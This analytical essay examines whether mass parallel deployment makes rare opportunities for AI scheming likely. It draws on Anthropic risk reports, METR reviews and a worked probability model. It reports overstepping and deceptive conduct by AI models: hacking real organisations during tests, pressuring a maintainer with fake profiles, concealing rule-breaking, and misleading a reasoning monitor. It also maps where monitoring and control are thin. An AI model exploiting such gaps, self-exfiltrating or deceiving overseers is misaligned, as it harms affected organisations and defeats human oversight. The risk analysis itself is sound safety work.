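# Mass parallel AI deployment and rare opportunities for scheming

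## Limited opportunity as a reason for reassurance

An AI system is *scheming* if it has aims its developers never intended and hides them from its overseers while acting on them or waiting for a chance to act. A scheming model behaves well in training and tests because doing so helps it pursue those aims. Scheming is therefore hard to rule out, since both an honest model and a patient, dishonest one would be expected to have a clean record.

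The systems in question are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and use computers. A model that works through a task largely by itself, running commands and editing files, is an *agent*. A model consists of numbers called *weights*, and a company can run the same weights on many machines at once. Each running copy is an *instance* with its own *context* (the instructions, conversation and files it is working from). Instances of one model share their weights, and so their dispositions, but an instance ordinarily has no information about what the others are doing. A *session* is one task or conversation that an instance handles.

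What an instance can do depends on where it runs. Its *affordances* are its tools, permissions and access to other systems. An instance that answers cooking questions in a chat window can do little besides produce text. Another instance of the same model, working as a programmer inside an AI company, may be able to run code, change the company's software and start jobs on its computers.

To do serious harm on purpose, an AI needs a motive, the ability, and an *opportunity*, meaning a session in which a harmful act is both possible and likely to go unprevented. Suppose a model wants to copy its weights to a computer outside the company (self-exfiltration) and has the skill to do it. It cannot try in a session without network access. If a human must approve every outgoing transfer, it can try, but it will probably fail and give itself away. It has an opportunity only where it has network access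 and the checks are weak or missing. Until such a session comes along, a scheming model has a strong reason to do its work properly.

Limited opportunity for scheming gives developers a reason for reassurance. Most instances have narrow permissions. Most are also short-lived and lose their context when the task ends, so they cannot carry out a plan that takes three weeks. Usually there is some oversight as well, even if it is only a user who reads the output or a program that scans the logs. Even a misaligned model could therefore do little. This reasoning is appealing partly because it does not require knowing the model's aims, which are harder to inspect than an instance's permissions, which a company can look up.

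Developers run a model through an enormous number of sessions, so an opportunity to scheme that is very rare in any one session may be almost certain to arise in some of them. If one such session is enough to cause irreversible harm, it is little reassurance that a typical session is harmless.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters switched off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). That is roughly 400,000 exchanges a day from one company's contractors. Something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each exchange would happen 133 times, on average, in that much traffic. The figure is not a count of opportunities to scheme, since one session can hold many exchanges and a chat with a contractor may offer a schemer nothing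 worth having.

### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic has cited limited opportunity as a reason for reassurance in a series of public risk reports. It released the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on 28 October 2025. The report assessed the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model, acting autonomously and against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

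Anthropic's case for reassurance about Opus 4 rested on more than limited opportunity. It relied on four factors: the limits of the model's capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures that limited its affordances. Anthropic called those measures "incomplete but nontrivial" and warned that substantially weakening any one of the four factors could raise the risk substantially.

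Much of the evidence was about Opus 4's limited ability. It often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and it was bad at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model receives an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and must complete the side task without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

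Findings like these are strong evidence against a long and delicate plot, but much weaker evidence against a single act. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require extended, reliable execution, and less about harms that "could result from one-off actions". It also acknowledged that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. The evidence therefore leaves open the possibility that matters to the argument from scale, a single bad act in an unusual session.

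Anthropic ran a test, designed with large-scale deployment in mind, in which the model had to commit blatant sabotage rarely enough to slip past spot-checks but often enough that at least one act would probably occur over a full deployment. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions that Anthropic thought most like real deployment with intermittent monitoring. It did somewhat better where monitored and unmonitored work differed obviously. These results are decent evidence that Opus 4 could not choose a low rate of sabotage and keep to it. They are less informative about misbehaviour that only an odd input triggers, because the frequency of such inputs sets the rate and the model does not have to choose one.

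METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low, but it had reservations about the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that Anthropic had not made clear which tasks the claim covered, and did not think it held for "simple" reasoning about misaligned goals or about whether the model was in a test. Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making it obvious. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it led to significant sabotage risk. The reservation still matters for one-off acts, because they may take hardly any reasoning, which would give a monitor that reads the reasoning fewer chances to catch them than it would have with a long plot.

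### February to June 2026: wider affordances

By February 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was giving it more to do. The company assessed the model in a report devoted to sabotage and in its broader *Risk Report* (2026), and rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". It now defined the threat as a model with access to powerful affordances within an organisation using them to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Opus 4.6 had such access, because Anthropic used it for research, training other models, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. Outside the company, Anthropic expected substantial use by the public, major governments and large technology firms, but knew less about how they would use it.

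In the same report, Anthropic says it would consider serious impact very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and worked only where people heavily reviewed what they did. It would consider such impact "highly plausible" if models routinely handled significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. A developer therefore creates opportunities by delegating work to its model, and it has strong commercial reasons to delegate more, so it cannot treat scarce opportunity as a fixed property of the model.

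METR again examined the sabotage report, in two versions. METR (2026) first assessed the text of 11 February, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with a text of 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March text, accepted the overall rating but recorded two major disagreements. The first concerned the evidence that Opus 4.6 was well aligned. METR thought the model might recognise artificial tests and behave accordingly, and it noted some milder misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The second concerned the evidence for what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new capabilities reliably. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

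METR still agreed with the rating, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. The absence of a major incident is sensible evidence about frequent behaviour, but much weaker evidence about an act that occurs once in many millions of sessions or that nobody would have noticed.

METR also asked for a condition that Anthropic had left out. It argued that the low rating should depend on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model better opportunities for sabotage, for example because of weaker safeguards. This is a good point and applies widely, because a company can restrict what its model can access on its own computers but has far less control over what customers connect the model to.

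In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, a separate risk, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. Again, one complaint was about a survey, which METR said had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

Anthropic's use of this reassurance changed most clearly in April 2026, in its *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered six ways the model might do harm: quietly underperforming on safety research, undermining particular projects, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, and keeping itself running inside the company without permission. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it worked extensively as an autonomous agent at Anthropic and had the opportunity to do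 most of these things. Anthropic therefore concluded that it could not "rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways".

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The assessment could no longer rely on the model having few opportunities to cause harm, so the rating depended on estimates of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date. It had not made the model generally available, so the assessment left out harms from outside use.

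Anthropic treated scale as a reason for reassurance in this report. It argued that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide coherent misaligned goals reliably across a high volume of use, so if they had been pursuing such goals, somebody would have seen warning signs. This argument is fair within limits, because the more often a model works toward a hidden aim, the more chances people have to catch it. Anthropic itself noted an exception, in which a model decides that it can't risk being caught and either does nothing or does only what would go unnoticed for months. It thought this very unlikely in models up to the level of Opus 4.6.

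High volume offers less comfort about *context-dependent misalignment*, misaligned behaviour that only particular inputs bring out. Anthropic did not expect such behaviour to be strategic or covert, and so did not expect significant harm from it at current levels of capability. But it said harm could occur if a context reliably brought out a rare misaligned act and also happened to offer a good opportunity for it, a conjunction it expected to be "rare, but possible". The argument from scale concerns the same conjunction, so the remaining difference is over how rare it is and how many sessions it could occur in.

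Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the technical document accompanying their release, originally described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low".

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Seven weeks later, in its report of 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model for internal use only.

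Several incidents had come to light in the preceding weeks. Anthropic had searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had hacked real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute revealed another incident on 4 August, described in a letter from the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026). During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

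None of this is clear evidence of scheming. The agent in the British test, for example, was trying to solve the test. But Anthropic's own search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, so a developer that examined a few thousand runs would most likely see none. The true rate may be higher, since the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a later letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

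The fullest published commentary on the August report is Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raised the rating to "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of its own assessment, not because it had found a model with hidden aims. Mowshowitz is inclined to say "medium", while granting that nobody has strictly defined these terms. An overall rating of "very low" would also have been inconsistent, because Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

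In the August case, the argument about opportunity is mainly that sabotage attempts would not stay hidden. As Mowshowitz puts it, a model would have to think about sabotage a lot to succeed even once, so somebody would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts this, partly because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some kinds of misbehaviour, so a dangerous kind might not stand out. Anthropic also failed to notice the three hacking incidents when they happened, and found them only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Human oversight is also thin at the last stage, where researchers read on the order of 50 agent records a week after automated filtering.

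Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic taking reassurance from misalignment being confined to particular contexts. Those contexts could be ones where the model is confident it is not being tested, or where it stands to gain a lot by acting, and either would weaken the reassurance. A misaligned act will usually occur where it can do little damage if its trigger is unrelated to opportunity, but if opportunity is the trigger, the rare misaligned sessions are also the rare dangerous ones.

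### Other developers

Such opportunities also exist outside Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", in which AI runs inside a company to pursue its own ends. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, it found that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal" rogue deployments. Starting a minimal deployment falls well short of sustaining one or doing serious damage with it.

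A related exercise gives this reassurance some support. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose written reasoning a company can read, would find it very hard to do the same. This is reassuring as long as models must write down their reasoning to plan an attack, but less so for acts that need little planning.

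OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less of an argument for outsiders to examine. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compared company documents and judged that Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model. It judged the same of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, though it credited OpenAI with substantially more relevant evidence. Redwood was mainly concerned that misalignment might spread from one instance to others during deployment. Of the companies it compared, only Anthropic had explicitly discussed that risk for a particular model, in its report on Mythos.

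Spread of this kind would weaken the part of the reassurance that depends on each instance running only briefly, because a plan could outlast a session if the instance left something for later instances to find. Redwood Research expects this risk to grow, partly because models are getting better at such strategies and partly because developers may deliberately give them lasting memory, continued learning after release, or access to context from a larger share of the company's work.

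## The argument premise by premise

The reply to this reassurance grants that a typical session is harmless. It runs as follows:

1. Some sessions contain a real opportunity.
2. Some of the instances in those sessions would recognise it.
3. Some of the instances that recognised it would act on it.
4. Some of those acts would succeed.
5. The number of sessions is very large.
6. Therefore, a success somewhere is likely.

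The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. "Some" could mean one session in a thousand or one in a quadrillion, and "very large" means little without something to compare it with. Suppose that one session in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) contains a successful harmful act, and that a developer runs a billion sessions. All five premises are true, but the chance of even one success is only about one in a million. The argument needs values for the success rate and the number of sessions, or at least a claim about how the two compare.

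### The rate for one session

Each of the first four premises has a probability attached to it:

- *o* is the probability that a session contains an opportunity.
- *r* is the probability that the instance recognises the opportunity, if there is one.
- *a* is the probability that the instance acts, if it has recognised the opportunity.
- *s* is the probability that the act succeeds, if the instance acts.

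Multiplying them gives the *per-session rate*, the probability that a given session contains a successful harmful act:

q = o × r × a × s

The multiplication is valid even if the factors are related, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For the same reason, *a* is not the rate of misbehaviour across all sessions, which developers more often measure. The same overall rate is compatible with very different numbers of sessions in which misbehaviour and an opportunity coincide. Suppose a developer finds that its model misbehaves in one session in a million, and that opportunities arise in one session in 100,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in one session in 100 billion, and a billion sessions would most likely contain no such case. If the model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity, they coincide in one session in a million, and a billion sessions would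 contain about a thousand cases.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) had earlier split up the risk in a similar way in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They wrote the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome as the product of three probabilities: that the AI can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. They thought numerical estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, and offered the split mainly as a way to organise the reasoning. The same caution applies to the numbers below.

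Their terms cover a model's whole lifecycle, so they include the effect of how much people use it. If a company ran the same model a thousand times as often, the probability of an unacceptable outcome could rise even though the model had not changed. A per-session rate separates the volume of use from the other factors, which helps when the dispute is about volume.

In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a simpler split, between the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds, and estimated the chance of an attempt from the model's alignment. In the notation above, the rate of attempts is o × r × a, so it also depends on opportunities and can rise even if the model's inclinations don't change. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, makes the related point that the same inclinations will do much more damage as companies give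 agents access to critical infrastructure and larger sums of money.

### The chance of at least one success

If the chance of a success in one session is q, the chance of no success is 1 − q. If the sessions are independent, the chance of no success in N sessions is 1 − q multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

When q is very small, 1 − q is almost exactly e^(−q), where e is about 2.718, so the formula becomes

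1 − e^(−qN)

In this approximation, the chance of at least one success depends only on qN, the expected number of successes. If qN is 0.01, the chance is about 1%. If qN is 1, it is about 63%, and if qN is 3, it is about 95%. We can therefore repair the fifth premise by requiring only that the number of sessions be large compared with 1/q.

The formula uses one value of q for every session, but a chat about cooking and a job with access to a company's servers carry different risks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a more general version in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, in which each query has its own probability of producing a bad output. They calculate the chance of at least one bad output by multiplying together every query's chance of not producing one and subtracting the result from 1.

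Using the average probability gives almost the same answer if all the probabilities are small, but understates the risk if a few are large. In the most extreme case, one session in a billion is certain to contain a success and the others cannot contain one. The average rate is one in a billion, so the simple formula gives 63% for a billion sessions, but the true chance is 100%. The argument therefore doesn't fail just because nearly all sessions have a rate of zero, since the average already includes them.

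*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. Using a single average rate is one example. The assumption that instances act independently is a more doubtful one, because they share weights and may all act or all refrain. A 1% chance that the whole model is a schemer is therefore different from an *a* of 0.01.

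### The law of truly large numbers

The statistical principle behind the formula is the "law of truly large numbers", which the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named in a 1989 paper on coincidences. Under this law, as Weisstein explains in *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, even an outrageous event will probably occur if the sample is big enough. It differs from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many trials tends to settle near its expected value.

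In *Coincidences*, Singal (2004) quotes the paper's two main illustrations. In the first, a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day. In a population of 250 million, it happens 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year.

The second illustration is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. A front-page newspaper story put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is the correct chance that a person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries will win both. Diaconis and Mosteller thought this was the right answer to "a not very relevant question". Millions of people buy lottery tickets, many of them repeatedly, so the better question was whether *anybody* would win twice. Statisticians at Purdue University calculated a better than even chance that someone in the United States would do so within seven years. Even for the four months between the woman's two wins, the chance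 was better than 1 in 30.

A developer who is reassured by how rarely a single session could go wrong is making the newspaper's mistake. But the comparison is imperfect, because lottery organisers set the odds of winning and know how many tickets they sell, so a statistician can work out what counts as "large enough". Nobody knows q for a deployed model. The law also doesn't apply to events that cannot happen, just as selling more tickets doesn't produce a winner if the lottery never holds a draw.

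### A worked example

Suppose, only for illustration, that one session in 100,000 contains an opportunity, an instance recognises one opportunity in ten, it acts on 1% of those it recognises, and one act in ten succeeds. Then o is 0.00001, r is 0.1, a is 0.01 and s is 0.1, so q is one in a billion.

Suppose also that the developer runs 10 million sessions a day. The chance of at least one success is about 1% after the first day, 26% after 30 days, and 50% after 69 days. After 100 days, the developer has run a billion sessions, so qN is 1 and the chance is just over 63%. After a year, it is 97%.

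The same billion sessions would contain, on average, 10,000 opportunities. Instances would recognise 1,000 of them, act on ten and succeed once. The developer should therefore expect nine failed attempts for each success, and there is a 90% chance that the first attempt fails. This offers some reassurance, because a developer that notices a failed attempt may be able to intervene before another succeeds.

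Anthropic makes an argument of this kind about Mythos Preview. It thinks that, for the most common risks, the model would decide whether to attack at each good opportunity more or less independently of the others. Anthropic argues that if the model attacked at least once, it would therefore probably attack several times. In support, it points out that even a model attacking at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack would, given many opportunities, have about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice.

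The calculation is correct, but it offers less support than it appears to, because more than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. The chance of no attack is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks again is only about 42%. Anthropic reasonably adds that a real model is unlikely to tune its rate so finely, but then the conclusion depends on the actual rate. The worked example has ten expected attempts, so a second attempt is almost certain. If every attempt succeeded and the expected number of successes were still one, there would be only one expected attempt and no failures to learn from.

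### Which premise carries the conclusion

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were. The volume stays at 10 million sessions a day.

| Change | Per-session rate | Expected successes in 100 days | Chance of at least one in 100 days | Time until the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 69 days |
| Opportunities are 100 times rarer (o = 1 in 10 million) | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 19 years |
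| Instances recognise every opportunity (r = 1) | 1 in 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 7 days |
| Instances act on every opportunity they recognise (a = 1) | 1 in 10 million | 100 | almost 100% | 17 hours |
| Instances act on one in a million (a = 0.000001) | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1,900 years |
| One act in 1,000 succeeds (s = 0.001) | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 19 years |
| Any factor is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

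Dividing any one factor by ten divides q by ten, but some factors could plausibly be much further than others from their values in the example. Recognition and success are both set at 0.1, so correcting either one upwards can raise q at most tenfold. The probability of acting could be a hundred times higher if the model is a determined schemer, or zero if the model has no harmful aims and no odd input brings out harmful behaviour.

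The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third premise. If a sceptic puts *a* at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at one in a hundred, the sceptic will expect to wait 10,000 times as long for a success, even if they agree about everything else in the example. For the chance of a success over the 100 days to stay below about 1%, the model would have to act on no more than one in 10,000 of the opportunities it recognised.

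The evidence about this premise is weak. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues included a term for whether an AI that can scheme will do so, but thought that the science was too immature for alignment to serve as a core safety argument. In April 2026, Anthropic did give weight to Mythos Preview's likely lack of inclination to cause harm. It counted this as a "moderate" mitigating factor for five of the six ways in which the model might do damage. For the sixth, in which the model keeps itself running inside the company without permission, it counted the model's likely lack of inclination to start such a deployment as a "weak" factor. These ratings offer some reassurance, but they are hard to translate into a claim that *a* is below one in 10,000.

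A developer could instead try to defeat the argument by making another factor zero. Cutting off network access, for example, rules out self-exfiltration. But the factor has to be zero in every session, including sessions where somebody has made a mistake. Anthropic runs Mythos Preview's actions in training and tests inside *sandboxes*, which are meant to isolate them from its other systems. It acknowledged that it may sometimes misconfigure a sandbox in a way that would let a model this capable escape. The probability of an opportunity would then be low but not zero.

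Still, the developer only needs q to be small compared with one divided by the number of sessions it will ever run, so no factor has to be exactly zero. Developers replace their models fairly often, so at 10 million sessions a day, a rate that would take 1,900 years to produce an even chance of harm is practically zero. But this margin shrinks as use grows, and 100 times as many daily sessions would cut the 1,900 years to 19.

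The fourth premise has also been publicly disputed. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. According to the safety case, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in. If this is right, a less stealthy model has almost no chance of success, and the number of sessions hardly matters.

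*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses two accidents to challenge the requirement for stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one change got through ordinary controls without any stealth and reached a system where it could do great damage.

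The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss did not exceed their $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike example is enough to show that severe harm does not *require* exceptional stealth, so limited stealth does not make *s* zero. But we can't estimate *s* from either example without knowing how many dangerous changes the same controls had stopped. Both examples were also accidents, whereas a model's reasoning might reveal sabotage before the change goes through.

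### One measured rate

No one has published a measurement of q for scheming, but there is a measured rate for a milder kind of misconduct. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions or ordinary norms to get around technical obstacles, usually openly. In less than 0.0002% of completions, Anthropic's automated monitoring found that the model was also dishonest about this rule-breaking or tried to make it harder to notice.

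A *completion* is a single response from the model, and a session can contain many of them. The rate is below one completion in 500,000. At one in 500,000, 10 million completions would contain about 20 cases, and a billion would contain about 2,000. Jones and colleagues note that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. At the same rate, a test of 5,000 completions would have about a 1% chance of containing a case.

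This conduct typically served the task the model had been assigned, and Anthropic had no evidence linking it to a hidden aim, so it was not scheming. All the severe incidents of this kind that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of the model. The 0.0002% figure is therefore not an estimate of *a*, which concerns only sessions where an instance has recognised an opportunity to do harm, or of *q*, which concerns only harmful acts that succeed. The monitoring may also have missed some cases, so the true rate of concealment may have been higher than the measured rate.

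*Scheming in the wild* has a similar limitation, although the harm in its more severe incidents is easy to see. These include deleted databases, a flash crash and an infrastructure outage. The study acknowledges that misunderstood instructions or a failure to foresee consequences could explain these incidents better than a hidden aim. They show that AI agents can do real damage, but not how often a model would do it on purpose.

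## What counts as an opportunity and how often one arises

The worked example assumed that one session in 100,000 contains an opportunity. Replacing that guess with a real figure requires a stricter definition of what to count. A session contains an opportunity if there is some act for which all of the following are true:

- The instance has enough access to carry it out.
- No person or automatic check is likely to stop it in time.
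- Serious harm would remain after somebody discovered it.

A session contains an opportunity only if a single act meets all three conditions. Suppose an instance could delete a file unobserved, but the file has a backup. It could also publish a customer's records, but only with a manager's approval. The session offers high permissions, a lack of monitoring and a potential for lasting harm, but neither act combines all three, so the session contains no opportunity.

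The definition leaves out the model's aims. An honest model and a scheming one have the same opportunities if they do the same job, so a developer can count opportunities without knowing whether its model is scheming. The definition also leaves out skill, which instead affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. METR used different categories in its *Frontier Risk Report*, sorting its findings into means, motive and opportunity, and putting "what harmful actions agents could take" under means.

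Whether harm can be undone once discovered depends partly on how long discovery takes. A company can easily undo a bad change to its software an hour later, but may struggle after six months of building on it. Companies are slow to contain even incidents caused by human insiders. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide to AI agents for heads of security, cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

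### Three cases

An instance that helps someone write recipes, with no access to other systems, can do little damage even if it gives bad advice. A million such sessions contain no opportunities for scheming, even if nobody logs or reads them. But an instance without access could do a lot of damage by giving bad advice to a user who has it, such as an engineer who is about to reconfigure a company's servers.

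An agent that can change the software behind a company's main service has enough access to do great harm. If a reviewer must approve every change before it takes effect, and would probably catch a harmful one, the agent has no opportunity. It may have one if the reviewer only looks at changes the next morning, after they have taken effect, because a review does not restore deleted data that had no backup.

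The reviewer might also look at a harmful act and let it through. In September 2026, Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the records of earlier break-ins by its models. The monitors caught the other break-ins but would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. So a fully reviewed session can still contain an opportunity if the review is easy to mislead.

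In the final case, the same agent has wide access but no reviewer checks its work. It has an opportunity if it could do something that the company couldn't later put right, and an agent that controls a company's main service almost certainly could.

### The overlap

A developer may know how many of its sessions are unmonitored and how many have high permissions without knowing how many are both. Suppose that 1% are unmonitored and 0.1% have high permissions. The share that are both is

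share with high permissions × share of *those* sessions that are unmonitored

The second number could be anything from 0% to 100%. The table shows the results for 10 million sessions a day, the volume in the worked example.

| How monitoring relates to permissions | Powerful sessions that are unmonitored | All sessions that are both | Number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer monitors every powerful session | 0% | 0% | 0 |
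| The two are independent | 1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Half the powerful sessions are unmonitored | 50% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| All the powerful sessions are unmonitored | 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

If being unmonitored and being powerful are independent, one session in 100,000 is both, which matches the rate of opportunities in the worked example. If all the powerful sessions are unmonitored, the overlap is one in 1,000. With that rate and the other factors unchanged, the time to reach a 50% chance of at least one success falls from 69 days to 17 hours. The overlap is only a rough guide to the rate of opportunities, because some unmonitored, powerful sessions will give the AI no way to do lasting harm, and some monitored sessions will contain an opportunity because the review comes too late or the reviewer is easy to mislead.

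Overall monitoring coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often opportunities arise. The developer needs to know what share of its powerful sessions is monitored. Suppose it raises overall coverage from 99% of sessions to 99.9%, which cuts the number of unmonitored sessions tenfold. If the remaining 0.1% are exactly the powerful sessions, one session in 1,000 is still both powerful and unmonitored.

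Developers want to watch the riskiest work most closely, so they may monitor AIs with more permissions more heavily. Anthropic does this to a degree. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, one of the company's main monitors for internal traffic reviewed 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else, though the last rate was applied inconsistently. Another monitor covered more of the traffic but read only the model's output.

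These rates depend on the type of software as well as the risk. An agent in an unusual set-up could have as much access as a common coding agent, but the monitor might review its actions at less than a hundredth of the rate. One might also expect experienced engineers, who often have wide access and build their own tools, to use unusual set-ups.

Testing can also produce the bad kind of overlap. Developers weaken safeguards in some tests to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

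### Why average permissions mislead

Suppose a company has 1,000 critical files and runs 1,000 sessions. It could let each session change one file, or it could let one session change all 1,000 and the others change none. Both arrangements average one file per session, but only in the second could a single bad session ruin all 1,000 files.

Real permissions seem to be closer to the second arrangement. Anthropic's guide for heads of security places everything the company deploys at one of two ends of a spectrum. Accounts at one end have only the access they need for a single business job. If the agents at the other end have much wider access, an average over both groups would be inaccurate for each of them.

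Opportunities can also cluster in time. At 10 million sessions a day, a rate of one in 100,000 could mean 100 opportunities every day. It could also mean 99 days with none and then 10,000 in one day, after somebody changes a setting. A developer that checked 30 consecutive days would have about a 70% chance of missing that day and might conclude that opportunities never arise. Three lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that developers should take the second pattern seriously.

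### Test runs with unintended internet access

Claude models hacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. One advantage of relying on limited permissions is that a company can look them up, but in this case the records would have been wrong.

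Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access. Mowshowitz overstates this by describing the models as having had open, unintended internet access that many times. The number of runs in which a model actually had an open connection may be much smaller.

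The figure of about one in 47,000 counts the three incidents. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same organisation, so six runs were involved in total, or about one in 23,500. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. After an automated first pass, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Anthropic found no further case as serious as the first four.

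Nearly the same events give a rate of either one in 23,500 or about one in 69 million (seven runs in 481 million), depending on which records the denominator includes. Telling whether the gap or the behaviour was rare would require the rate among runs with an open connection, which neither figure provides.

Other tests suggest that the incidents were rare largely because the gap was rare. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, deliberately giving them internet access. Ten runs, or about one in 12, led to unsanctioned action against real targets, by the rud.is commentary's count. Anthropic also built a simulated test that recreated parts of its own incidents. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30% of the time.

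These tests put models in situations that encourage misbehavior, so their rates would not apply to ordinary work. Anthropic is unsure how much weight to give its simulation. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume the rate would stay at one in 47,000 if it gave many more agents an open connection and a similar task.

The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three happened in April. Anthropic found those three on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted a search. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Some of the harm remained after discovery, since in one incident a model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

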